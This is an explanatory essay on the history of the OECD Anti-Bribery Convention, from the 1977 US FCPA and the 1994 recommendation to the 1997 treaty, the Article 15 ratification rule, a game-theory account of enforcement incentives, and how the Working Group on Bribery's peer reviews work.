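# The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention: from recommendation to treaty, and whether peer review can restrain competing states

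## Why governments tolerated bribery abroad, and what peer review is

States that join the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, formally the *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions*, promise to make it a crime to bribe another country's officials to win business. Governments negotiated the text at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, founded in 1961 and based in Paris. Thirty-three countries signed the Convention on 17 December 1997, and it came into force on 15 February 1999.

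The states bound by the Convention, called its parties, examine one another. Officials from some parties study another's laws and prosecutions, and the OECD publishes what they find. No court hears complaints under the Convention, and no agency can fine a state that ignores it. Governments had good commercial reasons not to prosecute their own exporters, so it is fair to doubt that such a mild process could get them to do so.

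### One contract and two bidders

Foreign bribery means offering, promising or giving a bribe to an official of another country to win or keep international business. Article 1 of the Convention includes bribes made through an intermediary, and an offer counts as bribery even if no money is paid. "Official" includes people who work for state-owned enterprises. The Convention deals only with the person who pays the bribe and leaves the official who takes it to that official's own country.

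In a hypothetical tender, a firm from country A offers to build a power station for $100 million. A firm from country B asks for $110 million, pays the energy minister $4 million through a local agent, and wins. The buying country's taxpayers pay $10 million more than they needed to, and A's firm loses a contract it should have won. But B's factory has work, and its government collects tax on the profits. A prosecutor in B who took up the case would spend public money to punish a local employer, for the benefit of people who do not vote in B.

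Davis (2023) sets out a general theory in *International Regulation of Law Enforcement* that states tend to under-enforce the law when a domestic firm's conduct harms foreigners. In a treaty clause about enforcement, a state promises to stop doing this in return for rewards from other states, or under pressure from them. By contrast, Brewster points out in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* that corrupt domestic officials harm the domestic economy, so Western governments had faced pressure to outlaw bribing them, though they did not always enforce the ban.

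There were also respectable arguments for tolerating bribery. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that bribes let businesses get round inefficient bureaucracies, and the World Bank once thought they could speed up large infrastructure projects. Most economists now think corruption harms growth, which gives a government a reason to want less bribery in the world but little reason to act against it before its competitors do.

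Some governments let companies deduct foreign bribes from taxable profit. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, the $4 million bribe in the example would cost the firm $2.4 million and B's treasury the other $1.6 million. A country-by-country survey by the OECD (2002) describes the old rules. Until December 2000, Luxembourg treated a foreign bribe like any other business expense, provided the company identified the recipient. Denmark, Norway and Iceland had allowed the deduction where bribes were customary in the recipient's country. Germany had refused it only if the briber or the recipient had faced criminal penalties, or if a prosecutor had used discretion to drop proceedings against either of them. Bribing a foreign official was not generally a crime in Germany, so that exception can rarely have applied.

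Zagaris (1985), in *Denmark Decriminalizes and Makes Deductible Foreign Bribes*, reported a Danish case in which a company won a deduction of about $730,000 for bribes it paid in Saudi Arabia. It is less clear how common such claims were. According to the OECD survey, few Danish firms asked for the deduction and the tax office was reluctant to grant it, but this is the government's account of its own practice. The United States refused such deductions even before it made foreign bribery a crime. Four months after the Convention was signed, the OECD (1998) reported that Ireland still allowed the deduction in principle, and that Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland had not finished legislating to end it.

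### The American law of 1977

The United States broke with other governments over foreign bribery because of Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Congressional hearings found illegal corporate gifts to Nixon's re-election campaign. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell their shareholders, then investigated the payments and found that companies were also using secret funds to pay foreign officials. It offered an amnesty to companies that came forward, and more than 400 did. The payments they disclosed totaled hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, by the U.S. Department of Justice and the SEC.

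The worst case was Lockheed, the country's largest defence contractor, which a $250 million federal loan was keeping out of bankruptcy. It had paid Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, and Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands, who took $1.1 million to influence Dutch procurement. Brewster (2017), in *Enforcing the FCPA*, finds that Congress worried most about the Cold War. Senators feared that bribes by American companies would embarrass friendly governments and confirm communist criticisms of capitalism. They hardly discussed the damage to poor countries, which is now the standard argument against foreign bribery.

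President Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the first national law against foreign bribery, in December 1977. It bans giving "anything of value" to a foreign official to win or keep business. The ban applies to American citizens, residents and companies, and to foreign companies with securities on American exchanges. Since 1998 it has also covered other foreigners who further a bribe while on American soil. The Act also requires listed companies to keep accurate accounts and maintain internal controls, so a company that records a bribe as a consultant's fee has broken the law even if nobody can prove where the money ended up. In 1988 Congress added two defences, one for payments that the host country's written law permits and one for genuine promotional expenses, such as flying officials out to see a factory.

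Business hated the bribery ban. In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, more than 30 per cent of the responding firms with foreign business named it as a cause of lost sales. These firms had an interest in complaining, and the survey did not count lost contracts, but their complaints carried political weight. The scholar Ellen Gutterman argues that Congress never repealed the law because no American politician could be seen to vote for corruption. Brewster partly accepts this explanation, but adds that successive administrations kept the law's cost to business low by rarely enforcing it. The Justice Department and the SEC brought 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and 428 in the following twenty years.

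So for two decades the United States was the only country enforcing a law against foreign bribery, and it rarely did so, while its diplomats pressed other governments for a treaty. Brewster attributes the later surge in enforcement to the Convention, which let American prosecutors charge foreign rivals along with American firms and so made the law politically tolerable at home. The timing fits this explanation, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law against corporate fraud, gave prosecutors new tools in the same period, and Brewster acknowledges that it mattered too.

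### Recommendations, treaties and peer review

A 1976 OECD declaration on multinational companies included a general principle against bribery, but according to Brewster the organisation did not follow it up and no member changed its policy. In 1994 the OECD addressed foreign bribery in a recommendation, which is adopted by the organisation's Council and commits members politically but, unlike a treaty, does not bind them in law. Lawyers often call this the difference between "soft" and "hard" law. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces these two categories with three scales that can vary independently.

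Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state. When a state breaches a binding rule, other states can make legal claims and seek remedies. Precision is how clearly the rule defines the required conduct, which limits self-serving interpretations. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for instance, is binding and precise but delegates little. In these terms, law is "hard" when at least obligation and delegation are high.

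Abbott and colleagues put recommendations one step from the bottom of the obligation scale, just above texts that expressly deny any legal force. The Convention, with its repeated "each Party shall", sits near the top. Its precision is uneven. Article 1 defines the crime closely. Article 5 bars states from letting national economic interest, relations with other states or the identity of the people or companies involved influence an investigation or prosecution, but nothing in the Convention fixes how many investigators a state must employ or how many leads they must follow. Anyone can check whether a country has passed the law, but, as Brewster stresses, it is much harder to establish whether the country is trying to use it.

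The convention is weakest on delegation. Article 12 commits the parties to "systematic follow-up" through the OECD Working Group on Bribery, where they review one another. Abbott and colleagues place "monitoring and publicity" fifth of eight steps on their scale for making and implementing rules, one above confidential monitoring and far below central enforcement. Even that ranking may be too high for the convention, since the reviewers are other parties rather than an independent third party. These scales also don't measure results, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether harder law changes what states do.

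Pagani's OECD study *Peer Review* defines the method as the systematic examination and assessment of a state's performance by other states, intended to help it improve its policies, adopt best practices and meet agreed standards. The OECD runs dozens of these reviews a year on many subjects. They end in findings and recommendations but carry no legal penalties. Any force they have comes from peer pressure, because officials have to explain themselves to their counterparts and, once a report is public, to their own press and parliament. The Working Group conducts its reviews in successive phases, examining every party on the same broad question before moving on to the next question.

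### The incentive to shirk

A simple game models the difficulty. Two exporting states, A and B, have both outlawed foreign bribery, and each must choose whether to enforce the law or shirk by not enforcing it. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each pair.

| | B enforces | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A shirks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If governments A and B both enforce, each gets 3, because their firms compete on price and quality in cleaner markets. If both shirk, each gets 2. If only one shirks, it gets 4, because its firms win contracts with bribes that their rivals dare not pay, and the government that enforces gets 1. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by shirking, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if B enforces and 2 rather than 1 if B shirks. The same is true for B, so both shirk and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both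 enforced.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, which the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo used to describe the bargaining over the Convention. Brewster applies it to the period after the signing, when each state has its law and must decide whether to spend money enforcing it. By December 2012, fifteen years after the signing, only thirteen parties had convicted a person or a company of foreign bribery. We would expect this in a prisoner's dilemma, though inexperienced prosecutors and hard-to-trace payments would also keep the number down.

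Suppose peer review exposes a shirking state with probability p, and exposure does reputational damage c. If B enforces, shirking brings 4 − pc on average and enforcing brings 3. If B shirks, the figures are 2 − pc and 1. Either way, enforcing is the better choice only when pc exceeds 1. If reviewers catch shirking half the time, c must exceed 2, and if they catch it one time in five, c must exceed 5. Review therefore fails if ministers don't mind being exposed or if reviewers seldom detect shirking.

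Another country may also prosecute the shirking state's firms. Let q be the probability of this and F the resulting loss to the shirking state, and suppose that firms avoid foreign prosecution if their own government enforces the law. The condition becomes pc + qF > 1. With p at 0.5 and c at 1, review contributes 0.5, which is not enough on its own. A 0.2 probability of a foreign prosecution with a loss of 3 adds 0.6, and the total of 1.1 meets the condition. If that probability is halved, the total falls to 0.8 and the state gains from shirking again, even though the review has not changed.

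The foreign term has not been small in practice. By Brewster's count, seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties up to the end of 2016 fell on foreign companies, and the ten ranged from $338 million to $800 million. If the prosecutor is a third country, q stays the same whatever B does, but if it is B itself, q falls to zero whenever B shirks. In the second case, if pc is below 1 and pc + qF is above 1, A's best move is to copy B. Both enforcing and both shirking are then stable, and which outcome the two states reach depends on what each expects of the other.

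The model leaves out a good deal, including that governments deal with each other repeatedly. In many repeated games the threat of retaliation deters cheating, but Brewster doubts that it can do much here. A state can aim a tariff at the country that broke a trade deal, but cleaner procurement in a third country benefits every exporter, and the states that enforce cannot exclude those that don't. Retaliation also requires an offence that others can see, and from outside, a country with idle prosecutors looks much like one with honest exporters, because neither produces any cases.

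Officials within a government can also disagree. Davis recounts that Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau pressed the attorney general to spare the engineering company SNC-Lavalin a criminal conviction, but the Canadian statute that implements Article 5 was an obstacle. When ministers and prosecutors disagree, outside criticism may work by strengthening one side's argument. Treating the state as a single player that suffers reputational harm leaves out this effect.

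Finally, both states in the game belong to the treaty. The U.S. Department of Justice and U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission counted 44 parties in June 2020, and China and India were not among them. Firms from countries outside the treaty can take over the contracts, and the bribery, that parties' firms give up, which Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) call leakage. The more business these outside firms take, the further the reward for joint enforcement falls below 3. If it fell below 2, both states would be better off shirking together, and peer review would have no dilemma to solve.

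## From the 1994 recommendation to the 1997 treaty

For twenty years the United States tried to persuade other exporting countries to adopt a rule like the FCPA, and for most of that time it made no progress. The fullest history of the attempt is in Pieth, Low and Bonucci (2014), *The OECD Convention on Bribery*, a legal commentary. Mark Pieth, the Swiss law professor who wrote the history, also chaired the Working Group, so he knew the negotiations firsthand and had some reason to think well of the group's methods.

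### Failure in the 1970s and a slow committee

In 1975 the US Senate unanimously passed a resolution calling for rules against bribery to be negotiated in the multilateral trade talks then under way. Brewster recounts that other governments blocked the idea because they did not regard corruption as a trade matter. American diplomats pushed harder at the United Nations, where the Economic and Social Council tried to draft a treaty on "illicit payments". Delegations split along Cold War lines, and rich and poor countries disagreed over whether every payment to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. The UN gave up in 1979. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, had drawn up rules of conduct to accompany the treaty, but they had little effect without it.

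Several senators had argued that passing the FCPA first would strengthen the American negotiating position. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should weaken that position. A country that enforces its bribery ban regardless of what others do has nothing left to bargain with, because its rivals already have their best outcome.

According to Brewster, successive administrations got round this by leaving the Act mostly unused. In the law's first five years, the Justice Department prosecuted only one company for bribery abroad, and the company paid a $50,000 fine. In the first ten years, the department brought fourteen cases. Ronald Reagan's appointees were openly sceptical of the law, and neither his administration nor George Bush senior's gave prosecutors the resources to enforce it. Companies therefore had most of the benefits of repeal, though they still ran a small risk of an embarrassing prosecution.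 They kept lobbying, some for repeal and others for a treaty that would bind their competitors too.

In 1988 Congress amended the FCPA as part of a large trade act and called on the president to negotiate an agreement with other exporting countries. Pieth and colleagues describe this as an obligation, but a Senate Foreign Relations Committee report of July 1998 said only that the act "encouraged" a treaty at the OECD. American diplomats treated the act as a mandate and asked the OECD in 1989 to start work.

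The OECD was a sensible choice, since its members were home to most of the large exporters and it had long experience of peer review. But the committee it set up, the Ad Hoc Group on Illicit Payments, moved slowly. Governments, including that of the United States, sent fairly junior officials. The OECD's Council renewed the group's mandate a year at a time, asking first for a comparison of national laws and then for studies of what might be feasible. No campaigning organisations and hardly any businesses took an interest.

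European officials justified their reluctance by arguing that American firms had other government help in winning contracts. Brewster quotes a World Bank official who recalled that Swedish diplomats thought it was easy for Washington to forbid bribes, because the White House and American embassies could press foreign governments to buy American. A senior French official told Brewster that French arms firms had to bribe to compete with rivals that had Pentagon subsidies and American export credit. The argument is self-serving but not absurd, since banning bribes favours countries that are good at using other inducements.

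Pieth and colleagues think the Bush administration would probably have accepted a refusal from competitors such as Japan, if only because it would have been a reason to weaken or abolish the FCPA. The Clinton administration took the matter much more seriously. From 1993 its secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who had been deputy attorney general when the FCPA passed, pressed other governments hard for an OECD text.

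Some American companies had also changed their minds. In 1992 General Electric paid $68.5 million to settle charges that it had used bribes to sell aircraft engines to the Israeli government. This was by far the largest penalty in the first two decades of the FCPA. General Electric's chief executive, Jack Welch, decided that the company would stop paying bribes, and it then lobbied for rules that would stop its competitors as well.

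### The recommendation of 27 May 1994

In 1993 OECD governments chose to write a recommendation rather than a treaty because they assumed soft law was the quickest way to align very different legal systems. The Council adopted it on 27 May 1994. It recommended that members "take effective measures to deter, prevent and combat" foreign bribery and added what Pieth and colleagues call a "shopping list" of laws for each country to examine, from criminal law to accounting rules.

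The OECD's *Council Recommendation on Bribery in International Business Transactions* (1994) left nearly everything open. The steps a government took "may include" changes to tax rules that indirectly favoured bribery. Bribery "can involve" offering an undue advantage to a foreign official in violation of the official's legal duties, but the Council did not define an official. A footnote added that some countries' notion of bribery also includes payments to legislators, candidates and party officials. The recommendation set no deadlines and did not require governments to make any conduct a crime, so a government could examine its laws, change very little and claim to have complied.

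The Council also instructed the OECD's investment committee to carry out "regular reviews of steps taken" and to propose what members might do next. Governments had promised almost nothing, but they had agreed to answer each other's questions about it regularly. Pieth and colleagues consider this the most important passage. It gave the officials in the group, which became the Working Group on Bribery, a standing reason to keep pressing governments to do more.

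### From examining laws to making bribery a crime

The group began with a survey, whose first results appeared in the OECD's *Implementation of the Recommendation on Bribery in International Business Transactions* (1996), a progress report to ministers. The information was partial, but it unexpectedly showed that existing laws in a number of countries, including criminal laws, might already apply to foreign bribery although they did not mention it. This made it harder for a government to object that such a crime was alien to its legal tradition.

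In October 1995 delegates from France, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States brought papers on how a country might criminalise foreign bribery. The following February the group invited prosecutors who worked on corruption cases. Analysis from these meetings exposed a flaw in the 1994 definition, which required a bribe to breach the official's legal duty. A court in Oslo trying a Norwegian exporter, for example, could have to establish what Indonesian law demands of an Indonesian official. The group's work produced an agreed definition of the offence in May 1997, which omitted the breach of duty.

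The group also found four ways a country could make foreign bribery a crime. It could write a separate offence, as only the United States had done. It could also rely on a general law against corruption, extend its law on bribing its own officials to cover foreign ones, or use its law on unfair competition. The group accepted some variation as long as the results were effective and co-ordinated, so no parliament would have to copy an American statute.

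In 1995 ministers recognised that making foreign bribery a crime could be effective where this was consistent with national legal systems. By the spring of 1996 the Working Group and its parent committee had concluded that this was "necessary", and in May ministers committed themselves to criminalising foreign bribery. They left open whether to use a treaty or another recommendation.

The OECD dealt with tax separately. On 11 April 1996 the Council recommended that countries which still allowed companies to deduct bribes "re-examine such treatment with the intention of denying this deductibility". The preamble tied this to the steps on tax that the OECD had called for in 1994. Those steps had involved examining the question, and the 1996 text added the aim of ending the deduction but still set no deadline.

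The Council noted that the trend towards treating bribes as illegal might help end their tax deductibility. A tax office can more easily disallow a deduction for a crime than for a lawful business expense, and the Working Group also argued that criminalisation would make the tax reform easier. Luxembourg still allowed the deduction more than four years after the recommendation. Because the tax rule never became part of the Convention, it is the best available guide, though a rough one, to how quickly members would have acted on bribery in general if they had stopped at recommendations. The criminal laws that the treaty brought about must, however, have sped up the tax changes.

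### The bargain of May 1997

By early 1997 governments agreed that foreign bribery should be a crime but disagreed about the legal form of their commitment. The Working Group had been preparing a second recommendation, under which each country would pass its own criminal laws based on a template and the others would monitor it. Pieth and colleagues call this approach "collective unilateralism". Several countries, led by France and Germany, wanted a treaty instead and proposed a draft that borrowed from recent European agreements. Germany suggested negotiating it at the UN, while France preferred the World Trade Organization (WTO).

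Pieth and colleagues expressly leave out what happened behind the scenes, so each side's suspicions have to be inferred from its position. The American government wanted criminal laws soon and could easily have seen the Franco-German proposal as a way to keep bribery off the agenda. A treaty on bribery had already failed at the UN. At the WTO, according to Brewster, other countries wanted better access to the American market in exchange for anti-bribery rules, and American negotiators refused. Even a successful negotiation might take years, and ratification would take years more. Throughout that time, any government could tell its parliament that it was too early to legislate.

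A recommendation looked just as unreliable to France and Germany. If either passed a criminal law and a competitor's bill then stalled in committee, it could not complain that the competitor had breached an obligation. The recommendation on tax gave them little reason for confidence.

Brewster reports that the British, French and German governments all resisted a treaty at first because they feared losing contracts. The later French and German enthusiasm for one is therefore a little suspicious, but their proposal alone doesn't reveal their motive, since a government that sincerely feared being undercut would also have insisted on binding its rivals.

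The Council settled the dispute on 23 May 1997 by adopting both approaches, with deadlines for each, in section III of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Combating Bribery in International Business Transactions*, which replaced the 1994 text. Members "should criminalise" foreign bribery by submitting bills to their parliaments by 1 April 1998 and seeking to enact them by the end of that year. The Council also decided "to open negotiations promptly on an international convention", which was to be ready for signature by the end of 1997 and to come into force twelve months later. The change from recommending to deciding mattered because an OECD decision, unlike a recommendation, binds every member that does not abstain. Governments therefore bound themselves to negotiate, even though the commitment appeared in a non-binding text.

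The order of the deadlines addressed both suspicions. Governments were to finish the treaty three months before their bills were due, so a minister presenting a bill in the spring of 1998 would know whether the country's competitors had signed. The April deadline for bills would stand even if the treaty talks collapsed, and a government could not avoid legislating by dragging out the negotiations. The Council also set out the same content for the treaty and the national laws in an annex of "agreed common elements", so governments did not have to wait for the treaty to know what their laws should contain.

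G7 leaders endorsed the timetable in Denver on 21 June, according to the Canadian justice official Donald Piragoff (in *International Anti-Corruption Initiatives*). France, Germany, Italy, the United States and the OECD secretariat contributed to a first draft over the summer, and a smaller group refined it at an informal meeting in Lugano in August. After formal rounds in October and November, the negotiators adopted the Convention on 21 November 1997, 182 days after the Council's decision. Ministers signed it in Paris on 17 December. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said at the ceremony that her country had stood "virtually alone" for twenty years (USINFO, *Albright at Signing of OECD Anti-Bribery Pact*).

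### What hardened, and when

Three scales from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (obligation, precision and delegation) help distinguish what changed at each step. The scores below are judgements based on the wording of the texts.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation, May 1994** | Low: a political commitment to take steps | Low: no required steps, no dates, "official" undefined | Low: a committee reviews what members have done |
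| **Revised recommendation, May 1997** | Low for the criminal laws, but a binding duty to negotiate | High: a defined crime, with deadlines | Low to moderate: members examine each country in turn |
| **Convention, November 1997** | High: "each Party shall" | High for the crime, lower for enforcement | Low to moderate: the same reviewers, now under a treaty |

Governments agreed on precise rules before making them binding. In the annex of May 1997, they agreed who counted as a foreign official, that local custom was no excuse, and that companies as well as individuals should face penalties. They also agreed that prosecutors "should not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest". Article 5 of the Convention kept that wording almost unchanged, with "shall" in place of "should". Governments would have found it much harder to agree on these words for the first time in a treaty,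 with lawyers from every capital weighing the consequences of each phrase, though this can only be a guess.

Some commitments did not become binding. The OECD called on governments in the annex to give prosecutors adequate resources, but no article of the Convention repeats this. The provisions on tax and most of those on public contracts also stayed in the recommendation, which remained in force alongside the treaty.

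Delegation hardly changed between May and November. The Council had already planned peer review of foreign bribery laws in the revised recommendation, which was not binding. Each country would first answer a questionnaire about itself, and the Working Group would then examine the country using a report that gave "an objective assessment" of its progress. Article 12 of the treaty made it a legal duty for the parties to co-operate in this follow-up and to bear its cost.

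### Article 15 and the fear of moving first

A country that signs a treaty is not bound by it until it ratifies, usually through its parliament, and a government that feared being undercut had reason to let others ratify first. During the negotiations, *OECD anti corruption convention leaves critical questions still open*, by the anti-corruption campaign group Transparency International, listed a schedule for entry into force "without unreasonable delay" among the unsettled points.

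The negotiators addressed this in Article 15, under which the Convention would come into force sixty days after five of the ten largest exporting countries had ratified it, provided that these five accounted for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports. Until then, a country that had ratified was not bound, so it risked nothing under the treaty by ratifying early. A holdout could not block the others indefinitely, because if the conditions were still unmet after 31 December 1998, any two countries that had ratified could declare themselves ready and bring the Convention into force between themselves.

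A table annexed to the Convention gives export figures for 1990 to 1996. Together with the ratification dates that Pieth and colleagues list, it shows how the conditions were met. The running totals use the dollar figures, so they differ slightly from the sum of the rounded shares.

| Ratified in 1998 | Country | Share of the ten's exports | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | Japan | 14.6% | 14.6% |
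| 10 November | Germany | 17.5% | 32.0% |
| 8 December | United States | 19.7% | 51.7% |
| 14 December | United Kingdom | 8.3% | 60.0% |
| 17 December | Canada | 6.3% | 66.3% |

The United Kingdom's ratification brought the total export share just above 60 per cent, and Canada became the fifth of the ten largest exporters to ratify. The Convention entered into force sixty days after Canada's ratification, on 15 February 1999.

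The formula gave the biggest exporters considerable power. If exactly five countries had to reach the 60 per cent, the Convention could not have come into force by this route without the United States, because the next five exporters together had only 57.5 per cent. Germany's ratification was also necessary, since the five largest exporters without it had 59.8 per cent. On a looser reading, a sixth country's exports could have made up the difference. Once the United States, Germany and Japan had ratified, any two of the other seven would have been enough. A German minister could therefore assure exporters that the treaty would not bind them under this rule unless it also bound the Americans.

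The dates on which national laws took effect are the best evidence that governments were afraid of moving first. In the table that Pieth and colleagues print, the laws of Germany, Japan and Korea all took effect on 15 February 1999, the day the Convention came into force. Canada's took effect the day before, and France's on 29 September 2000, the day the Convention became binding on France. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Apart from the United States, which only needed to amend its existing law, the only signatories with a law in force by the end of 1998 were Austria, Greece and Iceland, which together accounted for less than 2 per cent of OECD exports and so had little to lose.

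The Council's own deadlines worked less well. In early 1998, with the 1 April deadline approaching, Transparency International reported that most signatories had yet to present legislation to their parliaments. Leaders of the G7 countries and Russia promised at Birmingham in May 1998 to make every effort to ratify by the end of the year, and the five decisive ratifications followed that autumn. But early in 1999 the OECD counted only 12 ratifications among 34 signatories. About a year later, RFE/RL quoted an American official who complained of "lagging implementation" and named France and Italy among thirteen countries that had still not ratified.

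France had led the call for a treaty but did not ratify it until 31 July 2000. The delay would have seemed to confirm any suspicion in 1997 that the French government wanted a treaty because treaties are slow, although parliaments delay treaties for many reasons. The suspicion fits Germany badly, since it was the second large exporter to ratify.

Article 15 also had a weakness. It made entry into force depend on ratification, which required a document deposited in Paris but not a working law. The United Kingdom ratified in December 1998, but Pieth and colleagues date its implementing legislation to 14 February 2002, so for three years Britain's competitors had little more than its signature to rely on. Counting Britain's ratification barely changed the timetable. Without it, Korea's ratification on 4 January 1999 would have met both conditions, and the Convention would have come into force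 eighteen days later than it did. But the formula protected governments only against a rival that stayed outside the treaty, not against one that joined and did nothing.

### Which explanation fits the dates

Abbott and Snidal's *Values and Interests* (2002), an influential account of these events, argues that neither moral conviction nor commercial interest alone can explain the Convention. It divides the participants into those who act on values and those who act on interests, and attributes the turning points to the interaction between the two. In a footnote, Pieth and colleagues call its version of the run-up to 1994 incorrect, but the footnote does not identify the mistakes.

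The broad pattern fits the theory. From 1989 to 1993 the United States argued at the OECD mainly that its companies were losing contracts, and it persuaded few people. The Commerce Department, drawing partly on intelligence, counted about 100 cases before 1994, worth $45 billion, in which foreign competitors had allegedly used bribes. Such figures gave American companies a reason to want a treaty and, if anything, gave their competitors a reason not to want one. Progress came once politicians abroad also had to answer to voters who found corruption offensive. But the dates could hardly have refuted the theory, because it would be difficult to find any treaty without both idealists and lobbyists behind it.

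Brewster's explanation, that American officials held back on enforcement until the Convention let them pursue foreign companies too, is easier to challenge on the dates. But it explains very well why the United States kept demanding a treaty, because a law that was seldom enforced but never repealed gave business and Congress a constant reason to ask for the same rule abroad.

The timing of the change in enforcement fits Brewster's account less well. She writes that the government opened more than seventy-five foreign bribery investigations in 1998, a year after the Convention. But the article from which she quotes that figure appeared on 3 March 1997, before the Council had decided to negotiate a treaty. Officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission were predicting more cases that same month. Prosecutors were evidently preparing while every other government was still free to do nothing.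 They may have been anticipating a treaty, as Brewster suggests, and the ministers' commitment of May 1996 gave them grounds to. But if they had been strictly waiting until others were bound, they would have waited longer. Completed cases fit her account better, since the two agencies never brought more than five in a year before 2001, when they brought twelve. Investigations into foreign payments take years, so one would expect such a lag.

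Scandals are a good explanation for the 1994 recommendation. According to trade specialists whom Brewster cites, the French government supported it because they could not look soft on corruption while scandals were breaking in Italy and Germany and around French parties. A government in that position needs to be seen to agree to something, and the recommendation was easy to agree to because it required no steps. Such embarrassment may also have helped bring about the 1997 treaty, but while it explains why ministers wanted to sign, it doesn't explain why the text was so precise.

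Transparency International cannot have contributed much to the 1994 text, because no non-governmental organisation supported the OECD's early work. From 1995 the Working Group met regularly with Transparency International, business groups and trade unions. In the final stage of the negotiations, Transparency International drafted a letter in favour of the treaty, which the heads of large international companies signed. Pieth and colleagues call this intervention instrumental. The letter addressed the objection that mattered most to ministers, that exporters in their own countries would resent them for agreeing to the treaty.

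The World Bank began speaking out against corruption too late to explain OECD ministers' crucial commitment to criminalise foreign bribery. Its president, James Wolfensohn, publicly denounced "the cancer of corruption" on 1 October 1996, five months after the ministers had made that commitment. But research by economists inside and outside the Bank had been changing opinions before then, and his speech may have made it harder for governments to back out.

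The officials themselves (the chair, the OECD's secretariat and the delegates) can fairly claim credit for the treaty's text. When negotiations opened, they had a definition that prosecutors had helped to improve, four legal routes that suited different countries, and a plan for reviews. It is difficult to imagine a treaty in six months without these.

Leaders in the Americas asked for joint action against corruption at a summit in 1994. By March 1996 their governments had concluded a binding treaty, the Inter-American Convention against Corruption, more than a year before the OECD decided to negotiate one. Piragoff notes that it was the first treaty to provide for making foreign bribery a crime. But its clause on foreign bribery applied only subject to each country's constitution and the fundamental principles of its legal system, which left more room for exceptions than the OECD's later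 convention did. The comparison is suggestive at most, because the governments in the Americas were a different group with a much wider agenda.

The officials' patient methods did not work on their own, however. The OECD had used them from 1989 to 1993 and produced little but studies. After 1993 the difference was pressure from above and outside, first from Christopher's diplomacy, then from the scandals, and then from the business letter and the G7's backing for a timetable. American pressure also needed a suitable forum, as the failures at the UN and in the trade talks of the 1970s had shown. In *Rule-Making in the WTO*, Abbott (2001) asks why the WTO took no action on bribery in the 1990s, when many other organisations did, and attributes much of this to the political incentives of the major powers. At the WTO a rule against bribery was one more item to bargain over in exchange for market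 access, while at the OECD the same governments faced a committee that dealt only with bribery and had already agreed to let it question them about what they had done.

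## How the Working Group on Bribery reviews a country

Governments agreed in 1994 to answer to the Working Group on Bribery, a committee that now has 46 parties as members. The OECD's online description, *Working Group on Bribery*, lists the 38 OECD countries and eight others, including Argentina, Bulgaria and South Africa. The OECD's Council suspended Russia, also one of the eight, from the group in April 2022 over the war in Ukraine but made an exception for monitoring, so the other parties can still review it.

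### What a party has to do

Article 1 of the Convention defines a foreign official broadly, to include judges, legislators, local officials and the staff of international organisations. Bribing an official is a crime even if the money goes to someone else, such as the official's brother. The crime also covers any use of the official's position, even outside their authorised powers, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that the minister it paid had no authority over the contract. Parties must also punish those who authorise or assist the bribe.

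Article 2 requires each party to hold companies liable in accordance with its own legal principles. Under Article 3, penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and comparable to those for bribing the country's own officials. Prison terms must be long enough to permit extradition and legal assistance between countries. A country whose law does not recognise crimes by companies may use civil or administrative penalties instead. Each party must also be able to confiscate the bribe and the profits, or impose a fine of similar effect.

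Under Article 5, each party investigates bribery by its own rules but may not weigh economic or diplomatic considerations, a ban that British and Canadian ministers later tested. Article 12 keeps monitoring in the Working Group unless the parties agree by consensus to move it, so a government that dislikes its reviewers can't switch to a more lenient committee on its own.

The Convention's official commentaries call the standard "functional equivalence". Parties' measures must achieve comparable results but need not be identical, and no party has to change the fundamental principles of its legal system. In practice, this encourages governments to argue that their existing laws are sufficient. Brazilian law, for instance, punishes companies that finance or subsidise a bribe, and Brazil sees no practical need to add the Convention's wider language on incitement and authorisation. The Working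 Group rejected this argument in a follow-up report on Brazil (OECD (2026)) because it was not clear that the existing wording covered every form of complicity.

Two later recommendations added to what reviewers look for. The OECD adopted the first in 2009 to improve how countries prevent, detect and investigate foreign bribery. By 2018 the Working Group thought it needed updating, and the Council adopted a replacement on 26 November 2021. According to the OECD's summary, *The 2021 Recommendation on Anti-Bribery*, the Council added that embassies, tax offices and aid agencies should help detect bribery, and that governments should protect whistleblowers in private companies as well as in public service. It also set out principles for settling cases without a trial, encouraged governments to reward companies for good internal controls, and addressed officials who ask for bribes, whom the Convention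 does not cover.

None of this is binding, but the reviewers assess it alongside the treaty and use the same marks. In March 2026 they marked Brazil "not implemented" both for failing to extend its law on complicity, which the Convention requires, and for failing to train aid officials to report bribery, which appears only in a recommendation.

### Four phases

The OECD (2024) explains what reviewers examine in each phase. The dates in the last column are those of Brazil's reports.

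| Phase | What reviewers examine | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Whether the country's laws meet the Convention's standard | 2004 |
| **2** | Whether the country has the structures to enforce those laws, and how it applies them | 2007 |
| **3** | Progress on weaknesses found in Phase 2, changes in law or institutions, and enforcement results | 2014 |
| **4** | Enforcement efforts and results, unfinished business from Phase 3, and problems common to many parties | 2023 |

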